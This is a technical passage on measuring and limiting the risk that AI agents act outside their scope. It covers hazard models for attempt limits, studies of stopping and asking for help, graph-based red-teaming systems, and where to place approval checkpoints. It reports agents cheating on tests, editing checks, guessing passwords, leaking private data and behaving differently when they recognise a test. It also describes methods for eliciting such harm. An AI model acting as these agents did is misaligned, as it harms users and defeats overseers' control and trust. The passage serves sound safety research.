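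F(K) = Σ eₜ (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs from t = 1 to K. If the hazards are the same at every attempt, this is a geometric series:

F(K) = e[1 + (1 − h) + … + (1 − h)ᴷ⁻¹] = (e/h)[1 − (1 − h)ᴷ].

The bracket is the probability that the run has ended by attempt K, and e/h is the share of endings that are escapes.

If an agent never stops voluntarily, and completion and escape each have a hazard of 0.01 per attempt, the probability of escape within ten attempts is 0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰), or about 0.091. If each hazard is 0.10, the probability is about 0.446. With no limit on attempts, half of all runs would end in escape in both cases, but the escapes would happen much sooner at the higher hazard.

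Conversely, two very different agents can get the same test result. In the table, at each attempt, a slow agent has a 1% chance of completing the task and a 1% chance of escaping, while a fast agent has a 50% chance of completing it and a 5% chance of escaping.

| Limit on attempts | Slow agent escapes | Fast agent escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 43% | 9.1% |
| None | 50% | 9.1% |

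An evaluator who allowed ten attempts would rate the two agents as equally risky, but the slow one escapes almost five times as often with 100 attempts.

An operator can also use the formula to set a limit. If the operator will accept an escape probability of at most ε, and ε is less than e/h, the largest acceptable limit is

K = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down.

For a tolerance of 10%, this gives the slow agent 11 attempts, while the fast agent needs no limit. At 5%, the slow agent gets five attempts and the fast agent only one. Bouke stresses that this is not a guarantee, because it assumes that the hazards stay constant and don't depend on the limit.

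### Hazards that change during a run

There are good reasons to doubt that assumption. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. An agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks would succeed at 80% of tasks about a third as long. Ord later concluded that the chance of failing falls as a task goes on.

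*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the usual data can't establish whether the hazard falls within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose the hazard of failure per attempt is constant, at 1% on half the tasks and 20% on the other half. The average is 10.5% at the first attempt. By the eleventh, most runs on the hard tasks have already failed, so the average among the remaining runs is 3%, although the hazard has not changed on any task. The same could happen with escapes if a few tasks are much more dangerous than the others.

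The same steps can also be harder in a longer task. Zhao tested a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on chains of arithmetic. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the chain continued to step 48. A later experiment suggested that the longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the difference. An analyst therefore can't assume that a hazard estimated from short tests applies to the opening steps of a long task.

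Earlier failures can change the hazards as well. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models an agent that succeeds with probability p₀ on its first attempt and p₁ on later ones, when its context contains the failed attempts. Its chance of succeeding within K attempts is

p₀ + (1 − p₀)[1 − (1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹].

With p₀ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.2, three attempts succeed 68% of the time, compared with 87.5% if every attempt were as likely to succeed as the first. Agents may also become more willing to cheat as they retry. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), agents had up to five attempts at a research task, with feedback from reviewers between attempts. Bouke cites the study as evidence that agents try more shortcuts from one round to the next.

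Extra attempts are hardest to justify when the agent has stopped making progress. On the airline tasks in *The Verifier Tax* (2026), GPT-20B with ordinary tool access had completed 22.7% of tasks by turn 10 and no more by turn 30, so the last 20 turns could only add risk. GLM-4-9B rose from 14.7% to 28.7% over the same turns, so a single turn limit would not suit both models.

### Trying and succeeding

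Like the probability of a mistaken move in an error graph, the hazard of escape has two factors. Bouke writes it as

e = a × b,

where a is the probability that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt, if the run is still going, and b is the probability that such an attempt takes effect.

Two studies that Bouke cites show why the distinction between attempts and successes matters. Yu, Carroll and Bentley found that a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. Ivanov found that a model attempted them in 23 of 25 runs but succeeded in only three. The tests differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but counting only successes would make the second model look much better behaved.

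The split may also explain an apparent conflict between two results on reasoning effort. Xu and Wu found no unauthorised tool calls in 840 runs, at either low or maximum effort. In the ExploitGym tests, participation in the agents' message board rose from about zero at the three lowest effort settings to about 7% at the highest, according to Bouke's reading of an OpenAI chart. Bouke suggests that Xu and Wu's harness blocked the prohibited tools, which made b zero and would have hidden any change in a. Xu and Wu's agents did probe the rules more at maximum effort.

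Both a and b depend on the model and the environment together. Suppose a is 0.10 and b is 0.5, so e is 0.05. If the operator halves b by tightening permissions, e falls to 0.025 as long as a stays the same. But if blocked agents respond by trying twice as often, e stays at 0.05. The agent also influences b, because a skilled agent chooses attempts that are more likely to work. A measured value of a is therefore reliable only for the particular model, harness and environment tested.

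### Impossible tasks and the option to stop

If a task is impossible within its scope, s is zero, and the share of runs that eventually escape is e/(e + g). If e is 0.01 and the agent never stops, 63% of runs escape within 100 attempts, and all of them do eventually. If the agent instead has a 9% chance of stopping at each attempt, no more than 10% of runs ever escape, even though the chance of escape at each attempt is still 1%.

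The Hugging Face incident gives a rough idea of how much impossible tasks matter. From the 198 never-solved tasks among ExploitGym's 898, and their 93% share of the tasks discussed on the message board, Bouke infers that agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a never-solved task as a solved one:

(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

The calculation doesn't require the number of tasks discussed, which cancels out, but it assumes that both percentages refer to the same 898 tasks. Rounding alone could put the ratio anywhere from about 44 to 51. The ratio also compares tasks rather than attempts. Agents may have worked longer on the hard tasks, giving them more chances to find the board, and one agent's post may have led others to discuss the same task. Some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. OpenAI says its models "rarely 'gave up'", which suggests that g was close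 to zero, but it gives no rate.

Experiments provide better evidence that an option to stop helps. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in programming tasks to contradict the task description. For example, a test might require a function to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. The instructions told the agent to follow the description and to stop if the tests were wrong. An agent could pass only by cheating, for instance by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them.

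GPT-5 cheated on 54% of software repair tasks with contradictory tests. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's rate fell to 9%. The same option lowered the rate from 49% to 12% for o3, another OpenAI model, but had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Letting agents submit repeatedly, with feedback on what had failed, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

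The flag may have increased g, but it may also have reduced a by changing how agents approached the task. Bouke points out that the benchmark did not record flags as a separate outcome, so we can't separate the two effects using the published rates. Cheating on a test breaks the task's specification but doesn't necessarily affect any outside system, so the 54% isn't an estimate of how often agents would escape.

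Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, studied when agents running newer models should have stopped. They took solvable repair tasks and broke the environment, for example by making the source folder read-only. In each run, they marked the step at which the agent had seen enough to know that it needed outside help. Agents reached this point after about 7.5 steps on average, then made 39 more tool calls, and 34% of runs continued to the 80-step limit. Every unsafe request in these runs, such as guessing an administrator's password or disabling a test, came after the marked step.

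Adding a tool for asking a human for help, with instructions to use it, changed this considerably:

| Runs that needed outside help | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the step limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Tool calls after sufficient evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Made an unsafe request after sufficient evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Unsafe requests fell by more than 80% and tool calls by about half, so shorter runs may not fully explain the drop in unsafe requests. But if agents make most of their unsafe requests late in a run, cutting off the longest runs would reduce those requests by more than it reduced tool calls. The count of unsafe requests includes those the environment refused, so it reflects a, not e. Agents without the tool could already end a run honestly by marking their work as unverified, which suggests that an explicit invitation to hand over the task makes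 a difference.

The invitation did not work for every model. Qwen3-Coder 30B asked for help in only 19.7% of the runs that needed it. The invitation also led other models to give up in ten runs on temporary faults that would have cleared after two failed calls. GPT-5.6 Terra accounted for nine of these, and its success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues' *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) reports a smaller drawback. Across 12 models, explicit instructions about quitting raised safety by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03.

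One reason agents carry on may be that they don't recognise when they can't complete a task. In *BAGEN* (2026), after using 60% of their budget, models in runs that were going to fail still predicted more than 70% of the time that the task was feasible. An agent that decides to stop also needs a working command to do so. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 whose abort command failed had tried to stop, but its g was zero under Bouke's definition.

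### What evaluations would have to record

Bouke checked 102 evaluations of agents, published between January 2025 and September 2026, for the data that the model needs.

| What the evaluation does | Evaluations (of 102) |
|---|---|
| Records an out-of-scope effect or a broken specification | 87 |
| Treats safe stopping as a full outcome | 26 |
| Does both | 20 |
| Distinguishes blocked attempts from successful ones, at least partly | 23 |
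| Releases step-by-step records, at least partly | 26 |
| Merges an exhausted budget with failure | 79 |
| Does not make clear whether the agent knew its budget | 90 |

No evaluation recorded everything the model needs. Xu and Wu's study came closest, but it had no outcome for stopping.

Grouping runs that exhausted their budget with failed runs hides the difference between the slow and fast agents in the earlier example. After ten attempts, about 82% of the slow agent's runs are still going, compared with almost none of the fast agent's. Reporting those shares alongside the identical 9.1% escape rates would show that raising the limit makes only the slow agent riskier.

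The exact counts are less certain than the general pattern. One person wrote the audit, designed the model and chose the questions to suit it. A second reader independently checked 30 of the evaluations, and agreement ranged from 50% on what counts as one attempt to 90% on whether the evaluation recorded an out-of-scope outcome. A third pass settled the answers for 50 evaluations, but the other 52 had only one reading. If every partial or unclear answer counted as a yes, the number of evaluations that treat safe stopping as a full outcome would rise from 26 to 38, still fewer than half.

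To estimate the hazards, a log would need an entry for every attempt, with the following information:

- the attempt's number, in a unit that the evaluators chose in advance;
- the limit on attempts, and whether the agent knew it;
- whether the task was possible within its scope;
- whether the attempt led to completion, a safe stop, a blocked out-of-scope action, an out-of-scope effect, a shutdown by a monitor or none of these;
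- whether the agent tried to stop, and whether the harness let it;
- what followed any out-of-scope effect, such as detection or recovery;
- which model and task were involved, and which other runs shared the task or the environment.

An analyst could then calculate a separate hazard for each attempt. If 800 runs are still going at attempt 20 and four of them escape on that attempt, its hazard is 0.5%. Runs that reach the limit are included up to that point and don't count as failures. This method lets the hazard vary between attempts, and the statistics are not new. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies a similar method to a single event, an agent's first claim of a reward, in runs of up to 20 steps.

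Even complete logs would describe only the test conditions. Hazards measured in runs limited to 20 attempts may not apply to runs limited to 100, especially if agents know how many attempts they have left. Agents may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The share of runs with a shortcut fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor. This was a quick experiment in one environment designed to tempt the agent. But if newer models often recognise tests without such a hint, evaluators will measure a lower *a* than operators should expect in real use.

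## Using the graph to guide red-teaming

An evaluation can only find the kinds of harm that its tasks allow, and somebody has to think of those tasks. Red-teaming, which here means deliberately looking for ways an agent could cause harm, can't cover every possibility, because an agent with n tools can make nᵏ sequences of k calls. With 914 tools, that is about 640 trillion sequences of five calls. Most are pointless, such as checking the time five times in a row, but nobody can run them all to find the few that matter.

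Testers often ask a language model to suggest dangerous sequences. A graph of what each tool needs and what it changes gives them another source of ideas. This is useful because models tend to suggest combinations that were common in their training data, such as reading a file and emailing it to the wrong person, and may overlook an unusual chain through a payment service, a ticket system and a chat channel.

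### X-AgentRed

Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *X-AgentRed*, describe a system developed at Meta that builds such a graph and tests paths from it. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, does most of the work:

1. It reads the description of every tool and lists the tool's preconditions, effects and potential harms. A file-sharing tool, for instance, needs a document, a recipient and an account that may change the sharing settings. Its effect is that the recipient can open the document, and the potential harm is that the recipient shouldn't have seen it.
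2. It links one tool to another if an effect of the first could satisfy a precondition of the second. Creating a document provides something to share, but reading a document doesn't give anyone permission to share it. Jung and colleagues call the result the HarmFlow graph.
3. The system chooses a type of harm and a tool that could cause it, then walks backward through the graph, picking at random one of the tools that could come before.
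4. The model turns this path into a scenario, with a benign request from a user, a starting state for all the services, and a factor that could make the work go wrong.
5. The agent under test carries out the request in simulated services. If no harm occurs, the red-teaming model sends follow-up messages as the user, up to a limit.
6. If the run ends in harm, the system swaps some of the less important steps for neighbouring tools and tries again. If a step was blocked, it adds the missing precondition to the graph and rebuilds the path leading up to that step.

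The graph for 914 tools in 30 services has 29,367 links, or 3.5% of all possible ordered pairs, so each tool leads to about 32 others on average. If the links were spread evenly, the graph would reduce the number of possible five-call paths from 640 trillion to about a billion. That is still too many to test, but each call in the remaining paths has some reason to follow the one before.

In one run, a user asked the agent to sort out a customer's disputed subscription and send a summary to the billing team. Over a 12-step path across four services, the agent collected the customer's address, purchases, refunds and internal ticket details, and posted them all to a chat channel the company shared with an outside collections firm. Most of these steps were ordinary billing work, as in the earlier tuition reminder case, and the harm came from the information the agent had accumulated by the end.

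Jung and colleagues compared X-AgentRed with STAC and TRACE, two methods that rely on a language model to choose the tools. Each method produced 250 scenarios for each of four models. The table shows the harmful path rate, which is the share of scenarios in which two language-model judges agreed that harm had occurred, that it had a plausible cause and that all the user's requests were benign.

| Model under test | X-AgentRed | STAC | TRACE |
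|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.6% | 6.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 14.0% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.6% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| Average | 19.2% | 10.5% | 2.7% |

X-AgentRed's runs also used more of the available tools, averaging 41.5%, compared with 13.9% for STAC and 23.7% for TRACE. X-AgentRed needed fewer language model calls to write each scenario.

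It is less clear how much of this is due to the graph. X-AgentRed's runs averaged 23 tool calls, against about eight for STAC and three for TRACE, so they would have used more tools anyway. Jung and colleagues report no results for their system with only the graph removed. The follow-up messages may also matter a great deal. The judges found evidence of harm in the user's first turn in 1.1% of scenarios, compared with 19.2% over the whole run.

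The rates also depend on how many judges must agree. If one judge's verdict had been enough, the average would have been 43.1% instead of 19.2%. Each setting had only one run. Claude Opus 4.8 was one of the models tested, and it also wrote the responses of all the simulated services.

For error chains, the most serious limitation is that the twelve factors that can make a scenario go wrong include attacks as well as ordinary failures. Poor planning, an interface failure and a lapse in human oversight are on the list, but so are prompt injection and a poisoned memory. The user's request is benign in every scenario, but the environment may not be, so the 19.2% is not a rate of benign error. A company that wanted to study only errors could keep the graph and remove the attacks from the list.

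The count of harmful scenarios may also overstate how many separate weaknesses the system found. In one path, the agent looked up a meeting note, then located and unlocked a vehicle. The system substituted a slightly different lookup, and the agent again unlocked an unattended vehicle in a public garage. That counts as another path, but requiring confirmation before unlocking would block both. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their diversity measures describe which tools a path uses, not how many different causes of failure there are.

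### The same search with and without a graph

A second system, *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), provides a cleaner test of what a graph adds. It looks for agents that share more data than the user wanted. In the main example, a user asks an agent to take the payment date and amount from a transaction record and email them to an auditor. Without any attack, the agent sends the whole record, including the card number and security code.

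AgentRaft links two tools if the output of one could serve as input to the other. A quick check of data types removes most pairs, and a language model then removes the remaining pairs that make no sense. The program lists every path without loops from a tool that reads private data to one that sends data to outsiders, and a model writes five realistic requests for each path. The program sets in advance which fields the user wants to share, so any extra fields sent out are fairly easy to spot. Three language models vote on whether the extra fields were necessary for the task.

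To measure the effect of the graph, Lin and colleagues tested each version of the system on 76 leaking paths in a simulated office, with 150 requests to find them. The full system found 75. A version with the same three judges, but with requests that a model had written without the graph, found nine. When given twice as many requests, the versions without a graph found no more than about a fifth of the paths.

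This comparison favours AgentRaft because AgentRaft itself had found the 76 paths. A leak along a path missing from its graph could not count against it, and the graph lacked 67 of the 720 links in a graph that people drew by hand. The result is good evidence that a graph helps testers reach long paths quickly, but it doesn't show that AgentRaft's graph covers 99% of all leaks.

Lin and colleagues then tested five existing agent harnesses, all running the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the same tools. The agents overshared on about a third of the paths that they followed at least once (759 of 2,337). Among individual runs that followed the intended path, Claude Code overshared in 11.7% and Codex in 33.6%. The harness alone made this almost threefold difference, which supports treating the harness as part of the agent's profile when estimating the moves in an error graph.

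### Changing the request instead of the path

Other researchers search for failures without a graph, by starting from an ordinary task and changing its wording until something goes wrong. Jones and colleagues, whose definition of unintended behavior excludes slips, built AutoElicit, which does this for agents that operate a computer through its screen. It starts from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

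In the first stage, a language model studies a task and screenshots of the computer, suggests a plausible harm, and makes a small change to the instruction that might cause it. The change usually leaves out a detail or gives the agent more discretion. Other models discard suggestions that are unrealistic or that openly ask for the harm. This produced 361 starting cases, or seeds, from 66 tasks. In the second stage, the agent carries out the reworded task and a model reviews the result. If there was no harm, AutoElicit rewrites the instruction and tries again, up to ten times, after checking that each new version still sounds benign.

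For example, in one task the agent had to create an account with limited access to a server. When given a slightly reworded version of the task, the agent turned on password logins for the whole server, which made every account easier to attack.

AutoElicit found harm in 72.5% of the seeds for operating-system tasks and 60.8% of those for multi-application tasks when it tested Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025. The rates for OpenAI's Operator were 81.6% and 67.8%. On a smaller sample, the more capable Claude 4.5 Opus was no safer, with rates of 85.0% and 86.7%. About 10% of the Haiku seeds led to harm that the evaluating model rated high or critical.

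People who checked a sample of the reported harms confirmed 79.5% of them. If that share held for all of Haiku's operating-system cases, the 72.5% would fall to about 58%. A success also means only that at least one of up to ten versions of an instruction worked, and most successes needed at least one rewrite. When Jones and colleagues gave 117 confirmed instructions to seven other agents, three times each, 35% to 54% of the instructions caused harm at least once, depending on the agent. Vague requests to clean something up repeatedly led agents to delete too much.

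VERIHARM-BENCH, by Chen and colleagues, uses this kind of search to build a fixed test of coding agents for the harmful successes described earlier. A model rewords one of 200 shell-scripting tasks and writes a small program that checks for a particular harm. If an agent passes the task's original test and also triggers the harm check, the case becomes a candidate. Otherwise, the model gets up to four more attempts. The search produced 1,046 candidates, and Chen and colleagues kept the 150 that two language models rated highest for quality.

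They then tested four models that had played no part in building the benchmark:

| Model | Completed the task | Completed it with the harm | Completed it without the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Overall | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

In some cases, an agent made files writable by every user so that teammates could easily access them. In another case, a backup script followed a link out of its folder and copied a file of passwords into the backup.

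A program checks the final state of the files, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's opinion of the run. The check can still be wrong. Human reviewers examined 25 of the 150 cases and judged 21 valid, meaning that the request was realistic, the harm was unintended and the check worked. The benchmark also misses some harm, because each case tests for only one kind and can't detect a change that the agent later reversed.

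The benchmark includes only cases in which some agent had already caused harm, so the high rates don't mean that over half of ordinary coding tasks end in damage. The results do show that stronger models still cause harm in cases found with weaker ones, and that testing only whether the task is finished won't detect it.

AutoElicit and VERIHARM-BENCH reword existing tasks to reveal which ambiguous instructions an agent misreads, but the reworded tasks stay close to the originals. A graph can lead testers to a combination of services that no existing task uses, though it contains no information about how users phrase their requests. Testers could combine the two methods by choosing a path from the graph and then varying the request that leads the agent along it.

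### Looking for the most likely path

Neither kind of search looks for the most likely accidents. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three tasks in testing cars, aircraft and robots: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how probable failure is. X-AgentRed, AutoElicit and the search behind VERIHARM-BENCH all do the first. Such searches tend to settle on one failure and leave the rest unexplored, a known weakness according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

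Adaptive stress testing is a method for the second task. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. A learning program plays the part of bad luck. In a simulator, it chooses how the pilots fly when they are not following the system's advice, and it tries to bring the aircraft within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Its score has three parts:

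- At each step it receives log p, where p is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of the manoeuvre it chose. Since p comes from a model of real flights, strange manoeuvres cost it more.
- If the encounter ends in a near-collision, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If not, it loses points according to how far apart the aircraft were at their closest.

Adding up the logarithms leads the program to the most probable sequence that ends in a near-collision, much as Phillips and Swiler's method finds the most likely attack on a network. The penalty for distance guides the search before it has found any failure, because closer misses score higher than wider ones.

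Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found near-collisions in 18. In several of them, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to react, so the advice to climb or descend sent them towards each other. In tests with three aircraft, the program also found cases in which all three received conflicting messages and kept closing in. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. Ordinary random simulation with the same computing time found no near-collisions.

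The method can also compare two systems by searching for encounters in which one fails and the other doesn't. Lee and colleagues used this to find rare cases where ACAS X, though safer overall, did worse than the system it was due to replace. A company could do the same before moving its agents to a new model.

*ASTPrompter* (2024) applies adaptive stress testing to language models by training one model to write likely text that leads another to produce something unsafe. It doesn't cover what an agent does through tools. For error chains, the "bad luck" would be ordinary trouble, such as an expired password, a missing file, two similar names or a summary that drops an instruction. The company's logs would provide rough probabilities for these events, and an error graph could measure the distance to the harm by counting the preconditions still missing. A run where the agent has found a stray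 credential but not used it would score as closer to disaster than one where it has only met an error message.

The first obstacle is that an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. Lee and colleagues could replay an encounter exactly by reusing the same random numbers, but people testing agents would have to average over several runs from the same saved state. The second is that the answer is only as accurate as the probabilities it relies on. In some of the near-collisions, pilots suddenly swerved towards another aircraft, which Lee and colleagues believe is even rarer than their model assumed.

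### Possibility and frequency

When a search finds a path to harm, it proves the harm is possible for that agent with those tools, permissions and instructions. This is often reason enough to close the path. If the services were simulated, someone should first repeat the run on a copy of the real system, because a real service might refuse a call that the simulation accepted.

The rate at which a search finds harm is a poor guide to how often harm occurs in use. In the aviation results, the search found near-collisions in 18% of its encounters. A later prototype was tested on almost six million random encounters drawn from the same model of US airspace, and had near-collisions in about 1.7 out of 10,000. The search's rate was about a thousand times as high because the search chose what the pilots did.

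AutoElicit's results also don't show how often harm would occur in actual use. For Haiku and Operator, Jones and colleagues counted only tasks in which the agent had caused no harm in five runs with the original instruction, though a task that goes wrong one time in ten would pass this filter 59% of the time. Estimating the frequency of harm would require knowing how often real users write something like the reworded instruction. If one request in 1,000 has that kind of wording, and 60% of those end in harm, the wording accounts for six harmful runs in 10,000. The search gives some idea of the 60%, but the one in 1,000 has to come from records of actual use.

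Ranking models by these rates is just as risky. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites earlier work by Chouldechova and colleagues, who concluded that the conditions for comparing attack success rates across systems rarely hold. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol appear in both X-AgentRed and VERIHARM-BENCH, and they rank in opposite orders. In X-AgentRed, Claude Opus 4.8 caused harm in 7.6% of scenarios and GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.6%. On VERIHARM-BENCH, Claude Opus 4.8 had the higher rate of harmful success, at 72.0% against 50.7%. The two tests involve different tools and different kinds of harm, and X-AgentRed adapts its later scenarios to the model it is testing. A company choosing between the models would have to test them on its own tasks.

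The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's failure to find a risk doesn't necessarily mean the risk is low, especially if the team had limited access or resources. For example, one of X-AgentRed's paths at first ended harmlessly because the scenario lacked a login that an early step needed. After X-AgentRed added the login, the agent posted a company's financial holdings to a channel with 214 members.

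## Choosing where to place checkpoints

Once a company knows some of the paths by which its agents could do harm, it has to decide where to put checkpoints. A person who has to approve every step of a long run will soon stop reading the requests, so the company wants the set of checkpoints that needs the least human review while still having at least one on every path to harm.

### Dominators and cuts

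The simplest case is a graph in which all paths to harm pass through the same node, called a dominator in graph theory. In the deletion example, the credential error, the use of the wrong credential and the deletion all dominate the permanent loss, so a perfect check at any one of them would prevent it.

Often no single checkpoint can block every path to the harm. If an agent could destroy customer records either by deleting a disk or by overwriting a table, the company needs a checkpoint on each branch. A set of checkpoints that together block every path is a cut. Each checkpoint's weight might be the number of runs that will trigger it multiplied by the minutes a review takes, and the cut with the lowest total weight is a minimum cut. We can find it by treating each edge as a pipe whose capacity is the weight of a checkpoint there. The largest flow that can get from the start to the harm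 equals the total weight of the minimum cut, and algorithms that go back to Ford and Fulkerson's work in 1956 can calculate it quickly.

Jha and colleagues show how an intruder can get around a safeguard on a step that isn't a dominator. In their small test network, an intruder who wants control of the database machine has four kinds of attack available. Removing the attack on the remote-login service still leaves the intruder another route, though taking it sets off the intrusion alarm. Removing any one of the other three attacks stops the intruder completely.

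The pipe method assumes that each edge takes separate effort to close, but a safeguard usually covers a kind of action. The same action appears as a separate edge in every state where its preconditions hold. When Jha and colleagues enlarged their network to eight kinds of attack, the graph had 68,364 edges. A rule such as "confirm every deletion" might therefore close thousands of edges at once for the effort of one safeguard.

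Finding the smallest set of actions to guard is much harder. Jha and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every large case. They also showed that it is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem, where each path is a list of the actions it uses and the goal is to find the smallest set that contains at least one action from every list. Suppose one path uses a stray key and a deletion, another uses a stray key and an email to an outsider, and a third uses a mistaken name and a deletion. No single action is in all three paths, but guarding stray keys and deletions covers them all.

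A simple approximation is to choose the action that appears on the most lists, cross those lists out, and repeat. If no action appears on more than ten lists, the result is at most 2.93 times as large as the smallest set. A company with only a dozen possible safeguards doesn't need to approximate, because a computer can test all 4,096 combinations. For each combination, the computer removes the edges that it closes and checks whether the harm is still reachable.

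Placement also becomes simpler once a run is under way. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how to defend against malicious text by computing a minimum cut just before each tool call. The defence can't cut actions that have already happened, so it can only block the pending call or cut off some of the call's inputs.

### Three placements compared

In 10,000 runs of the deletion example, about 1,000 agents meet a credential error, 100 use a credential not meant for the task, and 10 delete a live volume, causing 5 permanent losses. Suppose a review at any of these points stops 90% of the runs that would otherwise end in a loss.

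| Checkpoint | Reviews | Expected permanent losses | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 99.3% |
| At every credential error | 1,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| When the agent uses a credential not meant for the task | 100 | 0.5 | 39% |
| Before every deletion | 10, plus legitimate deletions | 0.5 | 39% |

Each of the three checkpoints reduces the losses tenfold, so the best choice is the one that needs the fewest reviews. The last checkpoint has to review legitimate deletions too, because nobody knows in advance which deletions are mistaken. With 50 legitimate deletions, it needs 60 reviews, the fewest of the three. With 500, checking the use of unexpected credentials takes fewer reviews, provided that the system can recognise those credentials.

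The checkpoints also differ in what else they protect against. An agent might delete the wrong volume because two names look alike, without meeting a credential error. Only a review before every deletion would cover that path, which the graph leaves out. An earlier review can prevent other damage, since the 90 agents that used the wrong credential without deleting a live volume may have changed something else. But the earlier review is harder to do well, because only 10 of the 1,000 credential errors lead to a mistaken deletion, and the agent hasn't yet proposed a deletion at that point.

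None of these checkpoints makes a permanent loss unlikely over 10,000 tasks. A single checkpoint would have to stop about 99% of the harmful runs to bring the chance below 5%. Two checkpoints that each stop 90% would also be enough, if the second still stops 90% of the harmful runs that the first misses.

### Searching for an unguarded path

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks whether a workflow has a path around its human approvals. It works on agents whose developers have laid out the possible steps in advance as a graph, with nodes for language model calls, tools, branching decisions and approvals. The program extracts this graph from code written with any of four common frameworks, deletes every human-approval node, and searches from the starting node. If the search still reaches a tool that the developers have marked as sensitive, there is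 an unguarded path; otherwise, the approval nodes form a cut. The search takes time proportional to the size of the graph, so it can handle workflows with thousands of nodes.

Xavier and colleagues tested the program on 18 workflows they had written themselves. Five had structural defects, such as a drafted email with no route to the sending step, and ten had no human approval step. The count of ten comes from a simpler check for whether the workflow contains any approval node, so it doesn't measure how well the path search works. Some of those ten workflows arguably carried too little risk to need an approval. The rates also don't show how common these faults are in actual use, because the researchers deliberately wrote faults into some of the workflows.

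Some evidence suggests that real workflows often lack approvals too. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 public templates from the automation platform n8n and found that human approval gates were relatively uncommon, though users may add approvals when they adapt a template.

Agentproof can miss problems or report false ones. For one of the frameworks, it identifies approvals by looking for "human" in a node's name, so it can overlook approvals with other names. It also treats every branch as possible, so it may report paths that no run would take. If the workflow changes while it is running, the earlier result no longer applies. Agentproof can also check rules about the order of steps, but these need careful wording. An approval that comes after a deployment satisfies one of the example rules, even though that would be too late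 for anything irreversible.

The main limitation is that many agents have no explicit workflow. A coding agent like the one at PocketOS can call any tool after any other, so only a checkpoint directly before the dangerous action is certain to be on every path to it.

In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) propose a checkpoint of this kind. A separate program carries out the irreversible action, but only after verifying that a valid approval covers exactly that action and the path the run took. If the content changes after the approval, it is no longer valid. Their path checker made no errors on 999 artificial plans, some of which had a missing, unsuitable or incomplete gate.

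That test covers the checking algorithm, not the security of the whole design. The design works only if the separate program alone holds the credential. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that coding agents typically run commands with the user's own credentials within reach. Such an agent could perform the action itself, so a checkpoint on the graph may do nothing unless the company also limits the agent's credentials.

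### Placing automatic checks under a budget

Automatic checks don't take up anyone's time, but they can be expensive. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that verifying a single output could raise its cost up to 53-fold. To find out which steps most need checking, they introduced faults into more than 100 workflows. They altered a step's instructions, removed earlier context or replaced the step's output with a wrong one, then measured how much worse the final answer became.

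Faults in the last step did the most damage, because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step did the next most, since a misreading of the task can affect everything that follows. Among the intermediate steps, those that combined many inputs were the most vulnerable. The number of later steps that used an output made little difference. The resulting rule for a limited budget is to check the last step, then the first, then the intermediate steps, starting with those that have the most inputs.

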